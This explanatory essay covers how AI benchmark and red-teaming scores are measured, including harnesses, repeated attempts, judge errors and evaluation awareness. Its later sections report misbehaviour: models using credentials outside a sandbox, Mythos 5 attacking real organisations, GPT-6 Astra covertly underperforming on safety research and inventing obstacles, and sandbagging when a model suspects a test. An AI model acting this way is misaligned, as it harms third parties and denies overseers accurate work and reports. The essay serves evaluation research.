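*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compared four agent styles, one of which adds worked examples to the prompt, on 15 customer service tasks. Changing the style changed GPT-4o's score by up to 26.7 percentage points, and adding worked examples tripled the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. However, a 26.7-point difference is only four tasks, and Sonnet's score rose from 73.3% to 86.7% when one configuration was rerun unchanged. With so few tasks, chance could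 explain much of the apparent effect of style.

A larger reasoning budget doesn't always help. In 21 of 36 comparisons by Kapoor and colleagues, a higher reasoning setting did not improve accuracy. But the "high" setting for Anthropic's models allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, and newer models can gain a lot from a higher setting, as Claude Opus 5.5 did on the Intelligence Index.

A token limit can also lower scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that Epoch raised the token budget for its mathematics benchmark tenfold in November 2025 because models were increasingly exceeding it. Epoch then retested only some of the recent, high-performing models, so older scores still reflect the smaller budget.

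### Several attempts at each problem

Some developers count a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it fails one attempt with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, it fails all k of them with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose model A always solves the same half of the problems in a test and never solves the rest, while model B has a 20% chance of solving each problem.

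| Attempts per problem | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 2 | 50% | 36% |
| 3 | 50% | 49% |
| 4 | 50% | 59% |
| 10 | 50% | 89% |

B overtakes A at the fourth attempt. This can't be predicted from the single-attempt scores alone, because the formula applies to each problem separately. Putting A's average of 50% into it would give 99.9% after ten attempts, but A's actual score stays at 50%.

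Real models fall somewhere between A and B. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems across both. A model like A would have solved the same six both times. A model like B, with a one-in-eight chance on every problem, would have solved about 11 different problems on average. Additional runs eventually add few new solutions. According to Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, GPT-5 solved 46% of 290 easier problems at least once in 32 runs, but only one of those was a problem that no other run had solved.

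One success in ten attempts matters if someone can tell which attempt succeeded, or if a single success is enough to cause harm, as in attacks on a model's safeguards. A user who can't check the answers needs the model to succeed every time. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of ten successes in a row is p^10. Averaged over all the problems, this is still 50% for A but about one in ten million for B.

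### Equal conditions or the best for each

Testers can run every model under identical conditions, or run each under the conditions that suit it best. Identical conditions show which model to use in an existing system, such as a firm's own harness. Tailored conditions show what each model can do once people have adapted the software to it, which matters to anyone building a new product or estimating how much harm a model could do.

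The two approaches can give very different gaps between models. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Opus 5 by 13.1 points on average over Li and colleagues' four shared harnesses. If each model uses the best harness the researchers found for it, the lead is 3.2 points (60.3% to 57.1%). If each uses its own developer's harness, the lead is 6.3 points. Neither developer's harness was the best for its model on this benchmark.

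Comparing models on a shared harness may favor a model that happens to suit it, and comparing each model's best of several scores partly measures luck, because the scores are noisy. Testers also don't put equal effort into every model. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two models in its time-horizon study, and less on the others.

GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions, depends heavily on the harness used to test it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9%. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* explains that this required a harness that rival developers can't use, and that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard one. The 62.7% score is the right one for comparing Astra with other companies' models on the standard harness. The higher score shows what Astra can do with software that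 preserves its reasoning.

### Score against cost

A tester who reports only one score chooses a budget for the reader. A curve of score against cost lets readers use their own budget. Suppose each attempt by model A or B costs $1, and a program can recognise correct answers. A's score stays at 50% however much is spent, and B's rises past 50% between $3 and $4 per problem. A reader who can spend $2 per problem should choose A, and one who can spend $10 should choose B.

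The same chart can show both equal and best conditions. Separate curves for each harness compare the models under equal conditions. Each model's highest score at every budget, whichever harness produced it, shows the model under its best conditions. In Li and colleagues' results, GPT-6 Astra scored higher with the cheaper of two harnesses, reaching 60.3% with PI at $4.66 per task and 52.4% with DeepSeek Harness at $19.94.

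Kapoor and colleagues plotted the Pareto frontier for each of their nine benchmarks, which shows the agents with the best accuracy for a given budget. The most expensive model they tested was on the frontier for only one benchmark. They joined the points on each frontier with straight lines because a user can split tasks between two agents. For example, sending half the tasks to an agent that costs $1 per task and solves 40%, and half to one that costs $5 per task and solves 60%, costs an average of $3 per task and solves 50% on average.

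A cost curve in dollars goes out of date when prices change. The price of OpenAI's o3, for example, fell by 80% after the model's release. Publishing token counts as well lets readers redraw the curve at current prices. The frontier also depends on the unit. Claude Opus 4.1 was on it for one of eight benchmarks when Kapoor and colleagues measured cost in dollars, but for three when they counted tokens.

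### Isolating one ability

Researchers can measure one part of an AI system by keeping the other parts fixed. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) does this to measure how well models design experiments in AI research. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes each experiment and interprets the results. A separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. The benchmark has eight tasks, and each attempt is limited to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. At least two human experts tried each task with the same coding agent and limits.

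The score, called a compute multiplier, is the computing time the best expert attempt needed to reach a result, divided by the computing time the model needed to reach the same result. If the expert took 40 hours and the model 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier depends on the tasks, budget, coding agent and experts. It has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, while a score based only on the quality of the final result in the same runs has doubled every 14.6 months.

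Splitting experiment design from coding could have held models back, so Jaffe and Sherburn also let Opus 4.8 do both. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it only designed the experiments. The uncertainty is wide enough that splitting the work could still have a sizeable effect in either direction. The check also covered only Opus 4.8, which was itself the coding agent, so it doesn't show that other developers' models work equally well with that agent.

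On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn kept the coding agent fixed but changed the instructions, withholding the scoring rule and the practice scores. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, but Opus 5.0 scored far higher than Opus 4.5 under both sets of instructions.

### When the questions change

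Correcting a benchmark's errors makes new scores more accurate but harder to compare with old ones. Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, originally had 50 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that Epoch corrected 12 of them and removed seven on 12 June. Two of the remaining 43 are public, and Epoch scores models on the 41 private ones. The old version had 48 private problems.

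Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a post on a marketing blog, gives GPT-5.5 a score of about 35% on the old version and 72.5% on the new one. A rough calculation suggests that the corrections could account for nearly the whole increase, with no improvement in the model. A score of 35% is about 17 of 48 problems. Suppose all 19 faulty problems were private, GPT-5.5 had failed every one of them, and its results on the other 29 stayed the same. Its new score would be 17 out of 41 (41%) if it also failed the 12 corrected problems, and 29 out of 41 (71%) if it solved them all.

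Errors in the old version of FrontierMath make comparisons between the two versions unreliable. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on the old version, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the new one. Some of that 60-point difference comes from the errors, but it's impossible to tell how much from the two scores alone. Comparisons within the new version are more reliable. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on it and GPT-5.5 about 75%, both with Epoch's standard harness and maximum reasoning effort, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

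Testers can make scores from different versions of a test comparable again. They can re-mark the stored answers if only the marking was wrong, but they have to rerun the models if the question itself was wrong. Epoch did both in January 2026 after finding faults in two Tier 4 problems, though it reran only the models that had scored above 10%. Testers could also compare old and new models on only the unchanged problems, but the result would be less precise because it would rest on fewer problems.

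### Recording the conditions

Readers can make such adjustments only if they know how each score was produced. When OpenAI's FrontierMath scores for o3 differed from Epoch's, Epoch could only suggest possible reasons, such as a stronger harness, more computing power or a different set of problems.

The *Every Eval Ever* project aims to record this information in one standard format. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from several institutions, launched it in February 2026, according to its guide *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*. The project's paper, *Every Eval Ever* (2026), describes evaluation results as scattered across leaderboards, papers and logs in incompatible formats. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* says the project can automatically convert results from three widely used testing tools and covers nearly 5,800 models and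 633 benchmarks.

A common format shows where test conditions differ but doesn't remove those differences, and a converter can't recover settings that nobody saved. Even the model's name may not identify which version was tested. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model's weights without notice, and that services reselling access could supply differently compressed versions under the same name.

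## Attack success rates in red teaming

The number of attempts and other test conditions affect safety scores as well as capability scores. In red teaming, testers try to get an AI system to do something its developer forbids, such as helping with a crime. They often report an attack success rate, the share of harmful goals for which the system complied. The judge of compliance may be a person, a language model or a program that looks for certain words. The rate usually counts goals rather than attacks, so a tester who tries one goal 100 times and succeeds once can record a full success for that goal.

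Researchers use attack success rates to claim that one model is safer than another, that a new safeguard works, or that one attack method beats another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the rates often don't support such claims. They say a comparison is meaningful if it has both conceptual coherence, which means that the quantities being estimated are worth comparing, and measurement validity, which means that the reported rates estimate those quantities well.

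### Two years against three

The paper explains conceptual coherence with the example of a clinical trial. Suppose 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one. If both figures are for three years, they are evidence for the new treatment. If the 65% is for two years and the 40% for three, they are weak evidence about which treatment is better, because more patients on the new treatment may die in the third year. A larger trial would make both figures more precise, but they would still cover different periods.

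Chouldechova and colleagues found an unfair comparison in work on attack methods. Huang and colleagues (2023) tested their own method and an older one on Llama 2 13B, a chat model from Meta, and reported success rates of 89% for their method and 31% for the older one. For their own method, they collected 392 responses to each harmful request, used a scoring program to pick the most promising one, and had the judge mark that response. For the older method, they collected a single final response per request.

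Picking the best of 392 responses is almost the same as checking whether any of them succeeds. A request that succeeds on 1% of attempts has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts. The 89% and the 31% therefore measure different things and don't show which method works better.

Baselines often get fewer tries than the attacks they are compared with. Chu and colleagues (2024) gave each of 17 attack methods about 50 tries per request, but tried the unaltered requests only once. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unaltered requests 50 tries on Llama 2 7B, 83% succeeded at least once under one of the settings they tested. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on that model, and most of the others less than 60%. The two teams used different judges, so these figures aren't strictly comparable, but they are a reason to doubt how much the more elaborate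 methods add.

The 89% is worth reporting because a real attacker can keep trying, so a developer should care whether any of 392 responses is harmful. But a fair comparison would still give both methods the same number of tries. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much that number can matter for jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. On one model, a method allowed up to 25 tries had a success rate of 64%, compared with 32% for a method allowed one try. When both were allowed up to five, the first method's rate fell to 16% and the second's rose to 66%. The researchers also changed how the first method arranged its tries, so the new limit may not explain the whole reversal, and they ran each test only once, on 50 requests.

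Most attack methods also have settings, and researchers tend to publish the result for the best one. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tested one method under 36 settings on 100 requests. The best setting succeeded on 81% of the requests and the average setting on 16%, but every request succeeded under at least one setting. The success rate is therefore 81% for an attacker who knows the best setting and 100% for one who can try them all. Maple and colleagues want researchers to publish all three figures. The average is the least useful because it depends on which settings the testers include. Adding ten settings that never worked would lower it to about 12%.

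### When the judge is wrong

Two rates with the same estimand can still mislead if the judge makes mistakes. Let α be the true success rate for single responses. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts as successes. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Real successes make up a share α of the responses, and they add TPR × α to the measured rate. Real failures make up the remaining 1 − α and add FPR × (1 − α). The total is

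expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that are equally vulnerable. The error rates in the table follow from their figures.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate (α) | 50% | 50% |
| TPR | 76% | 90% |
| FPR | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected measured rate | 46% | 60% |

System B looks 14 points less safe only because the judge flags its responses more readily. Testing more prompts would make this false gap look more certain. Reporting the judge's accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, since it is 80% on both systems. The comparison lacks measurement invariance because the expected score depends on which system produced the responses, even when the true attack success rates are equal.

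Such errors can reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results from Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), who used two judges on two Anthropic models. A rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a language-model judge gave 64% and 36%.

Rankings of attack methods can change just as much with the choice of judge. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight methods on three small open-weight models. One method had the highest success rate, 96.0%, under a judge that counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The same method had the lowest, 2.7%, under a language model that also rated how specific and convincing the response was. The researchers read 50 of the responses this method got from one model, and 31 only restated the request. They didn't check their judges against independent human labels,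 so we can't calculate either judge's error rates from the study.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the largest human check, with 6,642 labelled responses from four models under five kinds of attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four widely used judges were often little better than guessing. A panel of judges would not solve the problem, because on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. In one comparison, the attack method with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after a correction for false positives.

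These results probably exaggerate how inaccurate the judges are in ordinary use. People labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded most of the plain refusals that are easy to label. For the same reason, the correction could remove false successes but couldn't add successful attacks that the first judge had missed. The study is strong evidence against trusting a flagged response without reading it, but weaker evidence about the judges' accuracy on all responses.

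False positives inflate attack success rates most when testers allow many tries. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent. A model that never complied would have an attack success rate of about 98% over 392 tries, the same as a model that complied 1% of the time and was scored by a perfect judge.

### Are the test prompts harmful?

An attack success rate also depends on whether the prompts labeled harmful really are, because answering a harmless question is not a safety failure. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts, ten for each of 16 kinds of content that AI providers' policies restrict. In some categories, models complied with 80% to 94% of the prompts on the first try, without any attack. One of these prompts asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and answering it would hardly break any provider's rules.

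Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the ten prompts on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues compared each prompt with the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying with one prompt would clearly break the policy, complying with two clearly wouldn't, and seven were borderline. Many of the ten asked whether the model could help with a campaign but didn't give the details it would need. Llama 3 answered one of these by asking for more information, and it refused the one prompt that was clearly against the policy.

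A model could therefore comply with nine of the ten prompts, and score 90%, without clearly breaking the policy once. The team made this classification itself, and a stricter reader could count all seven borderline prompts as violations. Even then, two of the ten would not belong in the test.

Comparing a model's attack success rates across categories is also a problem because nobody has matched the categories for difficulty. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. A higher rate for crime than for hate speech may only mean that the crime prompts were easier to comply with. The comparison would make sense if the prompts in each category were a fair sample of what users ask, since the rates would then show how often the system complies in practice. Existing prompt sets are a poor substitute. According to *Intent Laundering*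 (2026), two of the most widely used sets contain far more words that make bad intent obvious than real misuse does.

### What statistics can repair

If testers know the judge's error rates, they can solve the equation for the true rate:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives (46 − 16) / (76 − 16) for system A and (60 − 30) / (90 − 30) for system B, which both equal 50%. Epidemiologists use the same correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* notes that it fails when TPR equals FPR, because the test is then as likely to be positive for healthy people as for sick ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the correction to AI judges, estimating their error rates from a sample of human-labelled responses.

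The correction needs a reasonably good judge and enough labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when TPR and FPR are close. A one-point error in the measured rate becomes a 1.7-point error in the corrected rate when TPR and FPR are 60 points apart, and a 10-point error when they are 10 points apart. Too few labels can produce impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which tests whether models invent the items they recommend, three of four corrected rates for a film catalogue fell below zero. One of the judge's error rates for that catalogue was estimated from three labelled examples.

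Even if labelling only one system's responses would save money, testers need separate labels for each system, because the judge's error rates can differ between systems, as they did in the example. Correcting system B's rate with system A's error rates would give (60 − 16) / (76 − 16), or about 73%, which is further from the true 50% than the uncorrected 60%. Testers also need separate labels for each attack method, because attacks change how responses read. For a rate that counts any success in many tries, they also need the error rates of the whole procedure, including the step that selects a response.

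If testers save only a summary success rate, no formula can recover the individual results. For example, if 89% of requests succeeded at least once in 392 responses, the share of single responses that succeeded could be anywhere from about 0.2%, if each of those requests succeeded exactly once, to 89%, if each succeeded every time. Testers who keep every response can calculate the rate for any smaller number of tries and have a better judge re-mark them. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the existing records weren't detailed enough.

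Testers can only partly correct an attack success rate measured with a poor set of prompts. If they have a result for each prompt, they can drop the harmless prompts and recalculate the rate, but they can't learn anything about harms that the set left out. If nobody decided which population of requests the prompts represent, there is no true rate for the corrected figure to estimate.

### Replies and newer benchmarks

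*AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory*, an earlier workshop version by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2024), held that attack success rates generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems. The later paper takes a more moderate position and explains when they can be compared, which is more useful and easier to defend. A comparison of two models would meet its conditions if both were tested with the same valid prompts and the same number of tries, and the judge was checked on both.

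Published replies have mostly agreed. *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers*, a post from Promptfoo, a vendor of AI testing tools, draws on the company's database of more than 400 papers. Promptfoo regularly finds that it can't reproduce a published rate without reconstructing details the paper left out. Nguyen and colleagues build on the two conditions and recommend plotting success against the number of tries. They also suggest reporting the severity of a response separately from compliance. If a model's rate falls from 20% to 10%, it complies with half as many goals, but the danger has fallen by less than half if the remaining goals are the worst ones.

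*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) studies systems protected by several safeguards in a row. It distinguishes three questions: whether an attacker can get the same harmful request past each safeguard separately, using a different prompt for each; whether two safeguards fail on the same prompt; and whether the whole system fails. The paper labels each claim with the question it answers, because a prompt that passes one safeguard may not pass the next. Failure rates measured one safeguard at a time therefore don't predict the rate for the whole system.

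*A Coin Flip for Safety* offers a smaller benchmark, ReliableBench, of 41 requests on which judges are more accurate. This raises the judges' average accuracy to about 70%, but it also changes the quantity being estimated. The requests that are hardest to judge may involve subtler harms, and a model could be unusually weak on those.

HELM Safety, a Stanford University leaderboard, still averages five quite different tests into one safety score. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) used results for 81 models to examine the four tests that might measure how readily a model refuses harmful requests. On three of them, models passed 92% to 94% of the prompts on average, so these tests hardly separate the models. The fourth, HarmBench, still separates them, with an average of 67%.

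HarmBench combines direct harmful requests, requests with a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues found that three traits, one for each type, predicted unseen results better than any single trait did. Scores for the copyright requests correlated least with the others, at 0.45 and 0.60, compared with 0.79 between the other two types. One likely reason is that a model can reproduce only text it has memorised, so it may pass these prompts without being inclined to refuse anything.

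Mixing request types also affects comparisons between companies. Among OpenAI and Anthropic models with similar overall refusal ability, 13 of HarmBench's 398 usable prompts were harder for one company's models than for the other's. When Stewart and colleagues scored the three types separately, only one such prompt remained. Combining the types may therefore have caused most of the differences. However, separate scoring can also hide real differences between developers, and the sample had only 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models.

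### Showing that a failure is possible

Red teaming often has a goal other than measuring a rate, such as showing that a system can produce a certain kind of harmful response so that the developer can fix the problem. One real example is enough to show this, whether it took one attempt or 10,000. The prompts don't have to represent any population, and the tester can check the response by reading it instead of relying on an automated judge. Chouldechova and colleagues explicitly exempt this work from their critique.

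The exemption does not cover comparisons of failure counts. If testers find twelve failures in one model and three in another, they may have spent longer on the first or known its weaknesses better, so a claim that the first is less safe has to meet both conditions. Finding no failures also proves little. A model that complies with 1% of attempts would refuse 300 independent attempts in a row about 5% of the time, and a more skilled tester might succeed on the first try.

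## Rates of misbehaviour when a model may know it is being tested

An attack success rate measures how often testers can push a model into misbehaving. In other tests, testers give a model an ordinary task and count how often it misbehaves unprompted, for example by deceiving the user or exceeding its permissions. They treat this rate as a sign of the model's propensity, meaning how readily it behaves in a certain way under given conditions, as distinct from whether it can.

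Voudouris and colleagues, who treat propensities as dispositions, list conditions that might affect a model's behaviour. The prompt may present a harmful act as justified, the user may seem malicious or vulnerable, or something may suggest that the model is being observed. On this view, a model has a separate rate of misbehaviour for each set of conditions, and a single percentage is an average over the conditions the testers happened to include.

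Developers mostly want to know how often a model misbehaves in real use, but they estimate this from tests. Comparing two models this way requires measurement invariance, which means that models that would behave equally well in real use must get the same expected score. This fails if one model recognises tests more often than the other and behaves differently when it does. In the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) uses the term "evaluation invariance" for consistent behaviour whether or not a model believes it is being tested.

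### Two equally risky models

Suppose models A and B both misbehave in 10% of runs when they don't suspect a test, and never when they do. In the evaluation, A suspects a test in 20% of runs and B in 96%. A's measured rate is therefore 80% of 10%, or 8%, and B's is 4% of 10%, or 0.4%. B looks 20 times safer, but if neither model suspects a test in real use, both will misbehave 10% of the time.

Suspicion could also increase misbehaviour, because a model that thinks its surroundings are a game may do things it would otherwise avoid. The last column shows a hypothetical case in which both models misbehave in 10% of runs when they suspect a test and never when they don't.

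| | Suspects a test | Measured rate if suspicion prevents misbehaviour | Measured rate if only suspicious runs go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 8% | 2% |
| Model B | 96% | 0.4% | 9.6% |

If s is the share of runs in which a model suspects a test, then

measured rate = s × (rate when suspicious) + (1 − s) × (rate when unsuspecting)

A tester who knows only the measured rate and s can't work out both how often a model misbehaves when it suspects a test and how often it does so when it doesn't. Model B's measured rate of 0.4% is consistent with a 10% rate when it doesn't suspect a test, but also with a 0.4% rate whether or not it suspects one.

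The tester could count only the runs in which the model doesn't suspect a test. For B, that would leave 40 runs out of 1,000, so an estimated misbehaviour rate of 10% would have a standard error of about 5 points. Those 40 runs may also be unusual. If B fails to suspect a test mainly in dull scenarios with little temptation to misbehave, the rate measured in those runs will be too low.

### Five Claude models in a weakened sandbox

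In November 2026 Anthropic compared its new Claude Mythos 5.2 with older models on a test of more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to confine an agent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Mythos 5.2 as the version of Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, available to approved organisations. The table, based on Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files placed outside the sandbox.

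| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Mythos 5 | 39% |

Most of the scenarios could only be solved by leaving the sandbox, so these percentages don't estimate how often the models break out in ordinary work, where a permitted solution usually exists. The gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is about four scenarios in 1,800 and could easily be due to chance, but the drop from Mythos 5 is far too large for that.

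Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they might be being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Whether this suspicion could explain the improvement depends on how common it was, and the available figures differ widely.

According to cheema, Anthropic found signs of test recognition in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts from a separate set of automated audits, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. If these shares also held in the sandbox and suspicion always prevented misbehaviour, Mythos 5.1's 21% would imply a rate of about 32% when it did not suspect a test. A model with the same underlying rate that suspected a test 43% of the time would score about 18%. Mythos 5.2 scored 3.1%, so suspicion would explain only a small part of the drop.

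The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found much more suspicion in its tests of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, which considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). With 96% in place of 43%, the same calculation gives a predicted score of 1.3%, so suspicion could explain the whole drop. This is an extreme case because it combines AISI's figure for Mythos 5.2 with Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5.1, which might also have scored high on AISI's measure.

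The two measures count different things. AISI counted cases where a model considered that it might be in a test, even if it then acted as it would have anyway. For Anthropic's figure, an AI investigator examined readouts of the model's internal activity, and a judge counted a transcript only if recognition of the test seemed to shape a concrete choice. cheema objects that Anthropic's report hardly estimates how much recognition changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, the 3.1% is evidence about behaviour in this sandbox but only weak evidence about behaviour in real use.

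Counts of how often models write that they suspect a test may not be comparable between models either. OpenAI asked models to alter their written reasoning in specified ways. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-6 Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. A model with that much control over its reasoning might recognise a test without writing so, and a low count could therefore mean either that the model rarely suspected a test or that it rarely wrote down its suspicions.

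### Suspicion and worse behaviour

A security incident in July 2026 suggests that a model can behave worse when it suspects a test. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in a simulated network, with internet access switched on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 35%), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

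Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated too, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Its stated belief that it was in a simulation may therefore not have caused the attacks, so it is risky to discard misbehaviour from runs in which a model mentions a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting such runs as important evidence of alignment failures.

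OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports a similar pattern in less dramatic cases. Models with high rates of "metagaming", or reasoning about how a test works, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Part of the difference seems to come from what a model thinks is being tested. If it thinks the testers want to see whether it can finish a hard task, it may see a warning as an obstacle to get around.

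When two models have similar scores but one recognises tests more often, comparing them requires knowing how recognition affects misbehaviour. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests while showing more signs of recognising them. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, infers that OpenAI is losing ground. That follows if models misbehave less when they recognise a test, but if they misbehave more, the same scores would suggest an improvement.

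### The same code under two descriptions

The way testers describe a task can also change a score, even if the model doesn't suspect a test. In August 2026 OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra was abandoning working solutions and reporting invented obstacles when it helped with safety research. To check this, they built pairs of coding tasks. According to ITHome, the two codebases in a pair were technically identical and differed only in their variable and function names, comments and documentation. One version looked like safety research and the other like research into making models more capable.

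Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking list in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. Both versions used the same code under different descriptions, so the safety version can't have required more programming ability. Treating Astra's 10% as a measure of its ability would underestimate it by at least 6 percentage points and make Astra look worse relative to Sol than the capabilities version does.

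OpenAI then removed some of the runs to see where the gap came from.

| Runs included | Gap between the two versions |
|---|---|
| All | 6 points |
| Without explicit refusals | 5 points |
| Also without explicit decisions to withhold help secretly | 4.7 points |
| Also without any expression of ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

The last step suggests that ethical doubt was linked to the lost work, but doesn't prove that it was the cause. Doubts probably arise more often on some tasks than others, so removing those runs also changes the mix of tasks. An instruction to be careful gives more direct evidence, because the researchers added it themselves. thezvi reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that this instruction widened the gap by half.

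OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was trying to obstruct safety research strategically or to hide its abilities, and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. However, OpenAI can't exclude motives that never appear in Astra's written reasoning. The motive greatly affects how dangerous the behaviour is, but not whether the two scores are comparable.

### Eight safety benchmarks, three traits

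Conduct is also hard to compare because safety tests reward different things. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues collected answers from 192 language models to 5,255 prompts from eight safety benchmarks. They fitted a curve with a difficulty and a slope to each prompt, as Epoch does to each benchmark for its index. They counted an answer as "correct" if it did what the benchmark rewards, such as refusing a harmful request, answering a harmless one or telling the truth.

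The slopes varied about tenfold within every benchmark, so the simpler Rasch model did not fit the data. The researchers estimated one trait value per benchmark for each AI model. For the 134 AI models with complete data, they then looked for a few factors that could reproduce the correlations among those values. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

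The three factors were named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Truthfulness and refusal strictness were almost uncorrelated (0.01). HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, ranked models in much the same order (correlation 0.89). Both correlated negatively, at about −0.7, with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering requests that only look harmful. Five of the eight benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests and only one tests over-refusal, so a plain average of the scores would favour a model that refuses indiscriminately.

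The names of the other two factors are less well supported. Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench both test whether a model refuses harmful requests, but Do-Not-Answer belongs to the truthfulness factor and AdvBench to the contextual harm factor. The factors also match the methods used to mark answers. Language models mark all four benchmarks in the refusal factor, smaller trained scoring programs mark the two in the truthfulness factor, and searches for certain phrases mark the two in the contextual harm factor. Desai and colleagues found that a shared format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared concept did, so the factors may partly reflect marking methods. Marking all the answers again with one good judge would test this. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the names as summaries of the pattern, not validated traits.

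### Detecting deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues produced a simple version by telling models in their instructions that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The models then complied less readily with harmful requests than they normally do, which raised their safety scores.

One way to detect whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test is to look at which prompts it refuses instead of how many. Suppose a model with a given overall tendency to refuse has a 90% chance of refusing one harmful prompt and a 20% chance of refusing a subtler one. The chance that it refuses only the first is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, while the chance that it refuses only the second is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. Both results give a score of one out of two, but the second is suspicious because it is so unlikely.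 A person-fit statistic measures how unusual the pattern of answers is across a whole test.

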